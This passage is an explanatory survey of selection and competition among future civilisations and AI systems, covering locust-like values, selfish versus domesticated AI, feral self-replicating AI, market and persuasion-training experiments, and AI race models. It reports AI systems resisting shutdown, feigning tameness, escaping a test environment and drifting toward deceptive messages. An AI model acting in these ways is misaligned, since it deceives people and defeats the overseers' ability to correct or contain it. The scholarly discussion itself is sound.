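Carlsmith's main example is a value system he compares to locusts. Its only goal is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. When its settlers reach a galaxy, they burn most of it if that gets them to the next one 1% faster.

Nobody who wanted to use galaxies would burn them for speed without a rival. A civilisation that travels 1% faster gets 1% further in the same time and so reaches about 3% more volume. A paperclip maximiser that burned every galaxy for speed would give up nearly all its material for the chance to reach about 3% more. Two paperclip maximisers racing each other would therefore have good reason to agree to stop burning, but the locusts would not, because they want to burn galaxies.

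The effect of the 1% difference in speed depends on how far apart the rivals start. The slower civilisation does worst if both start from the same planet, because the faster one then reaches every distant galaxy first. If they start some distance apart, the slower one reaches nearby galaxies first, out to a hundred times that distance on the side facing away from its rival. If their homes are 2.5 million light years apart, about the distance from the Milky Way to the Andromeda galaxy, the slower one gets less than a millionth of the galaxies the two could reach. If their homes are a billion light years apart, it gets a little under half, because both run out of reachable galaxies before the faster one gains much of a lead.

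The slower civilisation could also burn galaxies until the last hop, when nothing further is in reach, and then keep what it finds. If galaxies are spread evenly and every hop is the same length, the share it can keep depends on the number of hops from its home to the edge of its territory:

| Hops to the edge | Share of galaxies in the last hop |
|---|---|
| **1** | 100% |
| **2** | 87.5% |
| **3** | 70% |
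| **10** | 27% |
| **100** | 3% |

If probes cross the whole distance in one to three hops, a civilisation gives up little by copying the locusts, and the strategy-stealing assumption nearly holds. If they need a hundred hops, it must burn 97% of what it reaches to keep up. In Hanson's model, short hops give selection many generations to work on, but they also mean that a civilisation must give up much more to copy the winners.

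Carlsmith admits that the example is a bit of a cheat, because he picks, from all possible value systems, a rival that wants exactly what others would agree to avoid. He takes some comfort from this, since such a rival may never arise. But selection at Hanson's frontier would tend to produce one. A listener at the talk suggested that half-locusts would come first, and Carlsmith agreed that the pressure would then be gradual, favouring whoever cares slightly more about growth for its own sake. He notes that Nick Land believes capitalism already works this way.

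### Scruples, dependants, haste and changing values

Locusts are only one way the assumption could fail. An agent that refuses to lie, steal or kill has fewer options than one that will do anything. Keeping promises can be an advantage, because others will make deals with an agent they trust, but only while the agent needs partners. The most competitive strategy might also involve tyranny or great suffering. Carlsmith grants that free societies have done well for about a hundred years, but regards that as a small sample of the political systems that might exist.

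Good agents may also be less willing to risk disaster. *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, an online post, gives a small game between two players, A and B, who value the outcomes differently:

| Outcome | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| **A wins** | 3 | 0 |
| **B wins** | 2 | 3 |
| **Both lose** | 0 | 0 |

A moves first and can surrender, pass, or gamble on a 60% chance of winning, with a 40% chance that both lose. If A passes, B gets the same three choices, and if both pass, each has an even chance of winning. B would gamble, because a 60% chance of a win worth 3 is worth 1.8, while an even chance is worth only 1.5. A can foresee this, so passing gives A a 60% chance that B wins. A values a win by B at 2, so passing is worth 1.2 to A, gambling is worth 1.8, and surrendering is worth 2. A therefore surrenders.

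A player with B's preferences would have gambled in A's place. A could do the same, but expects to do worse that way because it minds a disaster more than a victory for B. B would have no reason to accept an agreement that both will pass, since it would be worth 2.5 to A but only 1.5 to B, who can already count on 3.

Having dependants is another weakness. Someone who values living humans must supply them with air, food and shelter, and an enemy can take them hostage. A rival that cares only about machines can keep spare copies of them in many places.

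A cautious civilisation loses almost nothing if it has no rivals, but it can lose everything if it does. The universe's expansion is accelerating, so even a ship leaving now at nearly the speed of light could never reach a galaxy more than about 16 billion light years away. A civilisation that stays at home for a thousand years to think about what is worth doing shortens that distance by about a thousand light years, and so loses roughly one five-millionth of the volume it can reach. But if an equally fast rival leaves the same planet during those thousand years, the rival can reach every unclaimed galaxy first.

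Carlsmith's list also includes values that people find harder to argue for, and indifference to value drift, the gradual change of values from one generation to the next. Suppose two groups of equal size share the same values. One checks that each new generation still holds them, which slows its growth by 1% a generation. The other doesn't check, and each generation 3% of those who still hold the values lose them. After a hundred generations, the careful group is 37% as large as the careless one, but only 5% of the careless group still holds the original values. Anyone who holds those values should prefer to be careful, because the careful group has more than seven times as many members who still hold them. But carelessness has spread faster, and the careless group now makes up about 73% of the combined population.

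### Whether competition would leave anything worth having

A commenter on the published talk thinks Carlsmith is too worried about locusts. The commenter thinks there is about an 80% chance that conflict in space mostly favours defenders, and therefore estimates that leaving locusts alone would lose about 20% of the future's value. If defenders have the advantage, a peaceful civilisation could hold its galaxies using few of its resources and devote the rest to what it cares about. Carlsmith had already said in the talk that he is surprised how confident people are that defenders would have this advantage. Defence also protects only galaxies that a civilisation has already settled, so it wouldn't stop a faster rival from taking the empty ones first.

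The same commenter raises two other dangers that might destroy as much value as locusts do. One is a race to launch probes, which would hurt those who want more time to think. The other is vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which a small region of space falls into a lower-energy state and the change spreads at nearly the speed of light, destroying whatever it reaches. If a small group could trigger it, even good defences would not protect anyone.

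A more hopeful reply is that the winners would need many of the things people value. Locusts would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would keep learning. Carlsmith leaves open whether any mind that can form a picture of itself and the world is conscious, but if so, a world of locusts would contain a great deal of consciousness. He also thinks there may be no single best competitor, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. A world of locusts might then be as varied as an ecosystem, and he suggests that how people feel about nature today is a fair guide to how they would feel about that world.

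That comparison is less comforting than it may sound, because many animals starve or get eaten young. Intelligent, conscious beings can also be miserable. Tomasik notes that suffering seems to help animals learn quickly, so competition might preserve suffering for the same reason it preserves intelligence. He and Carlsmith both expect cooperation between powerful agents to last longer than kindness to the weak, who have little to offer in return.

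Tomasik reports Christiano's 2013 argument that selection does not favour selfishness as such. Anyone who cares about the distant future, whether for the sake of strangers or of copies of himself, has the same reason to gather resources now and spend them later. Selection should therefore favour patience, as it did among the traders whose discount factors decided who survived. This is a good reason to think that altruists could last, but it does not show that they would win, because a selfish person who expects to live for a billion years has just as much reason to be patient. Tomasik also expects competition to weed out altruists who help whoever is suffering in front of them, and such help is most of what people now mean by kindness.

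A listener at the talk asked why competition would erode goodness when firms compete by giving people what they want. Carlsmith answered that firms respond to what people want only as far as those people can pay, and gave malaria drugs for the poor as an example. If the richest buyers are machines that want to expand, the most profitable firms will sell them rockets and fuel, whether or not anyone in the economy is conscious.

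Peacocks' tails suggest that animals' preferences can affect what selection favours. A large tail makes it harder for a peacock to escape from tigers, but peahens prefer males that have one, so large tails spread. Future societies might likewise reward kindness or art by trading with, marrying or promoting people who are kind or make art. Selection would then favour whatever those societies admired, provided it did not leave them too vulnerable to outside threats. This works when success depends on other people's approval, as it does in a city or a trading network, but a settler who leaves for an empty galaxy does not need that approval.

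These replies are relevant to a wider dispute about whether competitive success will stop depending on values. Those who expect this argue that sufficiently capable agents will all compete equally well, whatever their values, and will be able to design successors that share their values exactly. The values that exist when this becomes possible might then last indefinitely. Those who doubt it answer that copying values faithfully takes a lot of resources, as in the example of the two groups, and that agents who don't mind what their successors want will stay ahead. Countries have had enormous influence through colonies that later broke away. Hanson wrote in 2003 that, without unified control over the universe, "there is simply no such thing as taking over evolution" in the long run.

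Values and success seem most likely to separate if copying a mind exactly takes few resources and settlement takes only a few generations, though neither is certain. If they stay connected, fixed human values have poor prospects, but so does an unchanging paperclip maximiser.

### Limiting the competition

Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require people to limit competition a good deal, at least from locust-like values. That could mean banning the creation of minds with such values, or restricting space settlement, population growth and weapons. A government able to stop every dangerous rival could also stop harmless ones. Carlsmith finds this frightening, and compares it to Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said that one of them would overthrow him.

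A world under one authority could also stop learning, or make permanent the mistakes of whoever first took charge. Carlsmith mentions the old guilds, which kept newcomers out of their trades and had little need to improve. Tomasik adds that ending competition need not end suffering, because a single authority might create suffering minds for its own purposes, for instance by simulating the history of life on Earth.

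Whether to limit competition depends on how likely the limits are to work and how bad the result would be if they failed. Suppose well-run limits would produce a future worth 100 and open competition one worth 30. If failed limits led to stagnation worth nothing, limits would be worth setting up if their chance of success were above 30%. If failure meant a tyranny worth −50, the chance would have to be above 53%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but people who agree about locusts could still disagree about limits because some fear tyranny more than others.

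There are options between open competition and general control. One listener suggested allowing every value system except the locusts'. Such a narrow ban would need less power than general control, though someone would still have to watch for locusts everywhere, including among the enforcers. Another listener said Carlsmith's conclusion sounded like what liberal democracies already do when they put particular limits on capitalism, and Carlsmith replied that his view was not far from that. Another asked what would happen if a civilisation that had limited itself met aliens who had not. Carlsmith said it would probably lose or get caught in a wasteful arms race, but he guesses that life is too rare for them to meet.

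Hanson (2008) argued that settlers' behavior will depend on how strongly people coordinate during one crucial era. For a rule about settling space, that era would probably end when the first fast ships leave. A patrol that leaves later at the same top speed can never catch them, so the rule would have to be part of the settlers' own values or the design of their ships.

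## Selection among AI systems: what gets copied and who chooses

Companies already run huge numbers of copies of some AI systems and abandon others. If AI systems crew the first ships to other stars, their values will depend partly on which systems people kept copying. AI researchers, biologists and philosophers disagree about whether this selection will favour systems that serve people or systems that are merely good at getting copied.

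### Hendrycks's argument that selection favours selfish AI

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that ordinary competition could produce dangerous AI even if no developer wanted it.

He first claims that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for selection. They vary, because an army and a bank want different things from them. They inherit traits, because developers build new systems from old ones, reuse training data and imitate rivals. They also spread unequally, because cheaper or more accurate systems win more users.

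Hendrycks then argues that competition weakens oversight. Suppose a company's AI has written good adverts from detailed instructions for a year. The managers start asking it to plan the next campaign itself, then give it a budget and let it hire people. Each step saves money, and a rival that paid someone to check every advert would be slower. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to keep delegating more until AI systems make the decisions that chief executives and politicians make now.

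He thinks selection will favour selfish systems once people stop checking them. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. One company may tell its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The agents will act alike most of the time, but the second has more options, so it will tend to earn more and attract more imitators. An agent that persuades its overseers never to switch it off will also last longer. Such traits could spread quickly, since millions of AI generations could pass within one human lifetime. A few careful developers could not prevent this while others built less careful systems.

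The weakest step in the argument is from less oversight to more selfishness, because extra options help an agent only if using them is profitable. If breaking a law earns £10,000 and the penalty is £1 million, breaking it is profitable on average only when the chance of getting caught is below about 1%. So whether lawbreaking agents spread depends partly on inspectors and courts.

Selection served people well in one of Hendrycks's own examples. Google Chrome displaced Internet Explorer because users found Explorer slow and unreliable, and Microsoft then built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome. Hendrycks also defines selfishness very broadly. He says an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly, but by that standard the power loom would be selfish too. Evidence that AI replaces workers therefore doesn't show that it will deceive people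 or seize power.

### Domesticated and feral AI

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that this makes selfish AI likely. They think Hendrycks starts with a definition of natural selection broad enough to cover deliberate breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only when selection is blind.

Hendrycks points to male lions, which kill cubs fathered by rivals so that the mothers will mate again. In the wild, this behaviour spreads because it leaves the killer with more offspring. But a dog that attacks people often leaves fewer offspring, because its owner kills it or stops it from breeding. Breeders have made many breeds meek and obedient in this way. Both lions and dogs meet Lewontin's conditions, so those conditions alone do not predict which traits will spread.

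Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and AI systems meet this test. People at OpenAI decided what to build and release, so GPT-4 did not have to compete with other models to produce GPT-5. Developers also make large planned changes and borrow ideas from unrelated systems, which makes AI development less like the gradual branching of species. They also have reason to discard a system that seems deceptive or power-seeking.

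Boudry and Friederich warn that domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army may choose the AI system that kills most effectively. Breeders can also do harm by accident, as when they selected pugs for flat faces and left many struggling to breathe. So the reply to Hendrycks is reassuring only if the people choosing AI systems want harmless ones and can identify them.

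An AI system that understood how people were judging it might only pretend to be tame. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system would already need selfish aims, so selection could not explain them. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks's account of where selfishness comes from, but, as they admit, it does not make a deceitful system less dangerous.

Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that competition among "feral" AI systems, which would copy themselves without human supervision as computer viruses do, could gravely endanger human societies. They add that intelligent feral systems might plan their own descendants instead of leaving them to blind selection. That would make the process less like natural selection, but no safer for humans unless the plans took humans into account.

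### The 2026 dispute about how near feral AI is

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels draw a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They believe AI could soon become capable of evolving in the second way, and that this danger has had too little attention.

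Boudry's reply to Müller and colleagues, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, describes Tierra as one of their examples of the ecosystem kind. Tierra is a sealed simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites appeared there without anyone designing them. Müller and colleagues think some current methods are moving in this direction. One is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version and tests the result. Boudry replies that this method is a form of breeding because people still choose the tests.

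Their main objection to the comparison with farm animals is that farmers select for traits such as milk or fur, which hardly affect how easily people can control the animal. Developers select AI systems for intelligence, the advantage that lets people control animals. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any human player and are no harder to control. But a chess program can only move pieces on a board. An agent that writes software and spends money has many more ways to avoid control, so its intelligence matters more to whether people can control it.

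Müller and colleagues also point out that anyone can copy and alter a model whose developer has published it, so no single breeder is in charge. Boudry replies that thousands of people bred dogs without a common plan, and that their different tastes produced many kinds of dog. Variety gives some protection, but less if the breeders share a harmful aim. For example, social media companies differ in many ways, but most of them want people to keep scrolling.

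Boudry accepts that feral AI would be hard to eradicate. Any imperfect attempt would spare the systems best at escaping it, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria behind. He still expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and security software, in which neither side wins for good. He adds, correctly, that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. But even without the ability to plan ahead, a fungus has wiped out dozens of amphibian species in recent decades.

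In July 2026 the two sides debated again in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued that even careful breeding can fail, because developers increasingly have to judge a complex system by its behaviour and may miss rare failures. A fault that occurs on average once in 1,000 uses has about a 37% chance of being missed in 1,000 tests, but would occur about 1,000 times in a million uses.

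In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry agrees that developers may not understand how their systems work, but notes that dog breeders knew nothing about genes. A faulty AI system can do harm more widely than a dangerous dog, which could bite only the people near it, because a company can put the same system on millions of computers in a day.

Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledge that this is not yet evolution. A reader of Boudry's essay raised an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that developers can lose control of their agents. Feral evolution would also require copies that keep running, differ from one another and pass on their differences.

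The two sides are closer on policy. Boudry doubts the precautionary principle his opponents invoke, because delaying a useful technology can also lead to deaths, but he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators need a way to measure when a system has become evolvable enough to require controls. Without one, they would have no agreed way to tell when selection is no longer breeding.

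Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao dispute the emphasis on selfishness in their 2026 *Philosophy of Science* paper, *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. An experiment with AI agents later that year showed that selection can do harm without producing anything like selfish motives.

### A market that selected agents for wrong answers

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, built populations of 20 AI agents that all ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent in a population got the same arithmetic problem involving multiplication of five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

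In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 units for each wrong answer. In another, errors cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. When an agent's balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt and the researchers replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt was a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. A language model did the rewording without being told how the market worked.

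For comparison, the researchers ran a version without money, in which they removed two agents at random each round and copied prompts from agents chosen at random. They ran each version ten times, with these average results:

| | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 25 | Tokens in round 1 | Tokens in round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fines for errors** | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| **Charge per token** | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
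| **No selection** | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

By the end, prompts in the market with fines included advice such as "Double-check your calculations", while prompts in the market that charged for tokens included "Silence is mandatory". Agents that write out their working use more tokens but make fewer mistakes, so the market that selected for brevity also selected agents that made more mistakes. No agent could have been scheming, because none knew the payment rules, remembered earlier rounds or learned how it had done.

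As with the dye works, what survival showed depended on the rules: accuracy in one market and inaccuracy in the other. The agents that survived the token charge were not profitable on average. An agent that writes 160 tokens a round loses 60 units a round and goes bankrupt in the seventeenth, while one that writes 309 goes bankrupt in the fifth. Selection favoured agents that lost money more slowly, much as Alchian's runner could win a slow race.

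Accuracy also rose without selection, from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, this change was not statistically significant, but the rewording may tend to make prompts more careful. The 94% accuracy reached with the fines is therefore better compared with 67% than with the original 37%. The charge for tokens left accuracy 57 points below that 67%, a larger difference than the 27-point gain from the fines.

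Because the underlying model never changed, the experiment cannot show whether selection would give a model new goals or make it resist control. It used one model and one kind of task, and the agents could not trade with each other or lie to customers. The simulated market also paid in full for answers that were wrong nine times out of ten. Few real customers would keep paying for arithmetic that bad, because it is easy to check, but more might keep paying for bad legal advice, where a mistake can go unnoticed for years.

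People set the payment rules, so these agents count as domesticated under Boudry and Friederich's test. The result is better evidence for their warning that domesticated AI can still be unsafe than for Hendrycks's prediction of selfish AI.

### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates or social media posts about news events. For each product, candidate or event, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by another language model, chose between them. El and Zou then changed the model itself by training it on the message the majority preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

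They summarise the results as follows:

- **Sales:** 6.3% more sales, with 14.0% more deceptive marketing.
- **Elections:** a 4.9% gain in vote share, with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric.
- **Social media:** 7.5% more engagement, with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

These figures are easy to misread. The gain in sales means that the audience preferred the trained model's pitch to the untrained model's in about 56.3% of comparisons, when equal models would each win 50%. The increases in harm are relative to rates that were often low. The sales figures also combine results from two training methods, and the election figures combine results from two models. The second training method alone gives these results:

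| | Points above an even split | Harm measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales, Llama** | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| **Elections, Llama** | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| **Elections, Llama** | 4.9 | Populist rhetoric | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| **Social media, Qwen** | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| **Social media, Qwen** | 7.5 | Encouraging harm | 1.6% | 1.9% |
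| **Social media, Llama** | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The increase in deceptive marketing is about three misleading pitches per thousand. One such pitch described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention the material. Qwen's disinformation rose much more, by about 31 posts per thousand. Llama's disinformation fell even as its posts became more popular, so gaining popularity does not always require more disinformation.

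El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on people, who chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This suggests that the simulated buyers predicted people's first impressions reasonably well, at least for sales. Only 2.6% of that model's pitches misrepresented the product, so the result does not show that people preferred deception, and the model probably owed most of its advantage to better honest writing.

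The simulated buyers never received the product, so they could not return it or warn their friends. Another language model judged which messages were harmful. El and Zou mainly compared trained models with untrained ones. A comparison with models trained on randomly picked messages would show more clearly how much the audience's choices mattered. Pilgrim and colleagues' version without selection served this purpose in their study.

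El and Zou's experiment weakens one of Boudry's arguments. He holds that a language model's apparent deception serves no interest of its own, because deceiving people doesn't affect how the model is copied in the future. In El and Zou's training, misleading messages that won the vote shaped the next version of the model. Companies that train on customers' reactions could create the same link between deception and copying without meaning to. They could also train against deception, as Boudry says they do, but only where they detect it.

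### When firms and states no longer need people

In all these cases, people still decide which AI systems to keep. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose this influence without any AI system rebelling. They think economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they could not work without human participation. A factory needs workers, who can strike or leave, and customers, who mostly pay out of wages. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to obey. The 1991 coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev failed partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament building.

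If AI can do all this work, firms and states will have less reason to keep people healthy, educated or content. Suppose a government collects £900 billion a year from taxes on wages and £100 billion from companies run by AI. A policy that cuts wages by 10% and raises those companies' profits by 20% would reduce its revenue by £70 billion a year. If the government instead collected £100 billion from wages and £900 billion from the companies, the same policy would raise its revenue by £170 billion a year, giving it a financial reason to adopt the policy even if it cared about people as much as before.

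Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues also argue that these losses would reinforce one another. Companies with few human workers could use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit them, while people with less income would find it harder to resist. AI systems might also produce most of the news and entertainment that shape what people ask for. A firm or country that tried to keep people in charge would risk falling behind its rivals.

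If automated firms did most of the buying, a company's survival would be much weaker evidence of human welfare than a bakery's survival is today. Past evidence that successful firms and states served people well may therefore be a poor guide to a time when firms and states no longer depend on people.

History gives some reason to doubt that being needed is enough to protect people. Plantation owners could not do without their slaves and treated them terribly, while many societies look after children and disabled people who will never repay the cost. Laws and moral beliefs clearly matter too. But slaves had little power to refuse, and the people who defend children can usually vote, work and protest. Being needed seems to protect people when they are also free to withhold what others need.

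People could also own the AI companies, or tax them and share the proceeds. Norway shows that a state with another source of money need not neglect its citizens. Its government receives a large income from oil, yet the country remains a democracy with generous public services. However, Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and its government still relies on Norwegians to staff its offices and army. Many other oil-rich states have used the money to avoid answering to their citizens. Shareholders also depend on courts and police to enforce their claims.

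A more powerful objection is that AI systems that really did what people wanted could help people keep control. They could warn people that they were losing influence, explain who was responsible and help them organise while they could still vote. This makes an unnoticed decline much less likely. Such systems would help less if everyone saw the danger but acting alone put a country at too great a disadvantage. A country that kept people in jobs that machines could do more cheaply would grow more slowly, so its government might hesitate unless its rivals did the same.

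## Models and experiments of a race among AI developers

A company that spends six more months testing an AI system gives its rivals six months to catch up. If most of the rewards go to whoever builds the first very powerful system, every company has a reason to test less, even if all of them fear an accident. Researchers have built mathematical models of such a race, and in 2026 some of them published results from people and language models playing it as a game.

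### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) set out what was apparently the first formal model of a race among AI developers. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.4, its AI has a 40% chance of working and a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

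A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival team's success is worth 1 minus a number called enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's skill, that the leading team is 0.2 ahead of its nearest rival, and that enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the rival can win by choosing just under 0.4. Winning that way is worth almost 0.4 to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. The rival therefore cuts its safety, and the leader has to cut its own to stay in front. Writing *s* for the leader's safety, Δ for its lead and *e* for enmity, the rival gains by overtaking whenever

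*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*)

This simplifies to *s* > Δ / *e*. The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, before the rival gains by overtaking. Here that level is 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4, where overtaking and losing are both worth 0.2 to the rival. A lead of 0.5 would let the leader be completely safe. With no lead, it would take no precautions.

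The most skilled team always wins under these conditions, so the race rewards a useful trait. But that team's AI would be safer if the runner-up were further behind or the two teams disliked each other less.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another. The following table uses their formulas for teams with an enmity of 1, whose skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. It gives the chance that the race ends in disaster:

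| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's skill, not even its own** | 0% | 60% |
| **Only its own skill** | 33% | 67% |
| **Everyone's skill** | 42% | 67% |

For any values of skill and enmity, the race is safest when no team knows any team's skill, including its own, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can work out exactly how much safety it must give up to win. It is less clear whether teams should know everyone's skill or only their own. Knowing everyone's can be safer if enmity is low and cutting safety matters more to winning than skill does.

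Adding teams raises the danger when teams know nobody's skill, including their own, or when they know everybody's. When each team knows only its own skill, extra teams can reduce the danger, because only the less skilled teams take risks and they are less likely to win against more competitors. For example, with an enmity of 0.5 and skill ranging up to 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%. Armstrong and colleagues still thought that encouraging teams to merge would usually help more than dividing them, and that building trust and agreeing on common aims would also help.

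In 2013, they thought researchers were effectively in the ignorant case, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish test scores that compare their systems with their rivals', so they have probably lost much of the protection that ignorance gave them. Each team in the model also chooses its level of safety only once, so no team can slow down, watch what its rival does and respond.

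### Firms that would rather stop together

In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if their competitors paused too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why firms with that preference might still keep going. In their model, each of two firms improves its technology at a steady rate until it decides to stop, after which it can't restart. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls as its rival's improves. While either firm is advancing, there is some chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits, in the worst case by killing everyone. The chance depends on the more advanced of the two technologies and disappears once both firms have stopped.

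If another month of development would raise all of a firm's future profits by 3% but carry a 2% chance of disaster, the firm should continue, because 1.03 × 0.98 is slightly more than 1. If the chance of disaster were 4%, it should stop, because 1.03 × 0.96 is slightly less than 1. So if the rival's technology is held fixed, a firm continues as long as the proportional gain in profit exceeds the disaster rate. The size of the profits doesn't matter, because a firm that earns more has more to gain from each improvement and also more to lose.

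If each firm immediately sees the other stop, the more advanced firm stops between two limits. The lower limit is where a monopolist would stop, meaning a firm whose rival had never advanced from the starting point. The upper limit is where a firm would stop if it always believed its rival would advance no further. Such a firm overestimates the profits from continuing, so when even that firm wants to stop, continuing can't be worthwhile. If one firm stops at the upper limit, the other sees it and stops too. Both know this in advance, so neither goes past it.

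The upper limit may still be very dangerous. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms share a growing market, and the one with better technology gets the larger share. If the units of time are years, the lower limit is about 1.9 years and the upper limit about 3.5. Both firms continue to the upper limit in the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh plot for this case. The total chance of disaster by then is about 78%, compared with 44% at the lower limit. If the firms always split the market equally, both would stop after about a year, with a 22% total chance of disaster.

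These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. But they show that firms can be rational, watch each other perfectly and stop voluntarily, and still probably cause a disaster first. This is partly because each firm in the model counts only its own lost profits and ignores the people who would die in the disaster, so even the monopolist may go further than those people would want.

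### Late news and doubts about the rival

A firm that stops is in a worse position if its rival can't see that it has stopped. The rival keeps improving and taking its customers, and the risk of disaster continues. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, both firms may race until disaster comes, because neither gains by stopping alone. If it travels fast enough, both eventually stop, but each would like the other to stop first. They therefore hold out for a while, and on average they overshoot the upper limit by an amount similar to the delay in the news.

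Slow news that a rival has stopped can cause an endless race, but how slow it must be depends on how much the firms could save by stopping. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a disaster arrives after one year on average if either firm keeps going. Racing until then is worth about 1.2 times a firm's current annual profit, while stopping together at once is worth 10 times that profit. A firm would therefore gain by stopping first even if its rival took almost 15 years, on average, to notice. The rival would have only about a 6% chance of noticing before the disaster, but stopping together is worth so much more than racing that slow news alone is a weak reason to race.

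Doubt about the rival does more harm. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm might be of a kind that never stops, whatever the other does. In the same example, if a firm takes two years on average to notice that its rival has stopped, the outcome depends on how likely each thinks it is that the other is willing to stop:

- **Below about 9%:** both firms always race until disaster.
- **Between about 9% and 17%:** willing firms may stop together at once, or both may race until disaster, depending on what each expects of the other.
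- **Above about 17%:** they can still stop together at once, and an endless race between two willing firms becomes less likely as trust rises. If each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is willing, the chance of such a race is at most about 4%.

The firms need little trust in this example because stopping together is worth much more than racing. They would need more trust if the reward for stopping were smaller.

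Where trust is very low, a modest improvement in monitoring could do harm, although a larger one can help. A firm that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped can keep racing until it has proof. Suppose each firm thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is willing to stop. If news of a stop takes two years to arrive on average, waiting for proof is too dangerous, so willing firms can agree to stop together. If it takes 15 months, each prefers to wait for the other, and both race until disaster. If it takes nine months, a firm can stop first, because a willing rival will soon notice and follow.

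Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals' skill makes a race more dangerous, while in this model quick news about whether rivals have stopped usually makes it safer. It may therefore be better for companies to know whether their rivals have stopped, but not how skilled they are. In practice these are hard to separate, because an inspector who can confirm that a company has stopped training will probably also learn how far it had got.

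The model assumes that no firm can restart after stopping, which makes stopping more convincing than it would be in reality. If a firm could secretly resume work after its rival had stopped, the rival would need to keep checking for years. The model also has only two firms, though the argument for the upper limit works with more. It assumes that both firms know the disaster rate at every stage, and that the danger comes from developing the technology rather than using it. It also assumes that the danger ends when development ends, although a released system could continue to do harm.

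### When careless developers take over

Those firms work out their best moves in advance, whereas developers in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) tend to copy whoever is earning more, so the strategies that earn more spread by selection. Developers race in pairs. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at normal speed. An unsafe one might move 1.5 times as fast, but has some chance *p* of a setback in which it loses everything.

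Suppose the finish is near and the prize is much larger than anything the developers earn on the way. The prize is worth 100 to a developer that wins at normal speed. Payoffs count per unit of time, so winning 1.5 times as fast makes it worth 150. Two safe developers share the prize and get 50 each, while two unsafe ones get 75(1 − *p*) each. If *p* is above one third, both developers do better when both are safe than when both are unsafe.

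Selection follows a different comparison. If half the developers are unsafe, a safe one gets 50 half the time and nothing the rest of the time, for an average of 25. An unsafe one gets 75 or 150 before setbacks, for an average of 112.5(1 − *p*). Unsafe development therefore does better in an evenly mixed population unless *p* is above about 78%. If unsafe developers move *s* times as fast as safe ones, the two thresholds are

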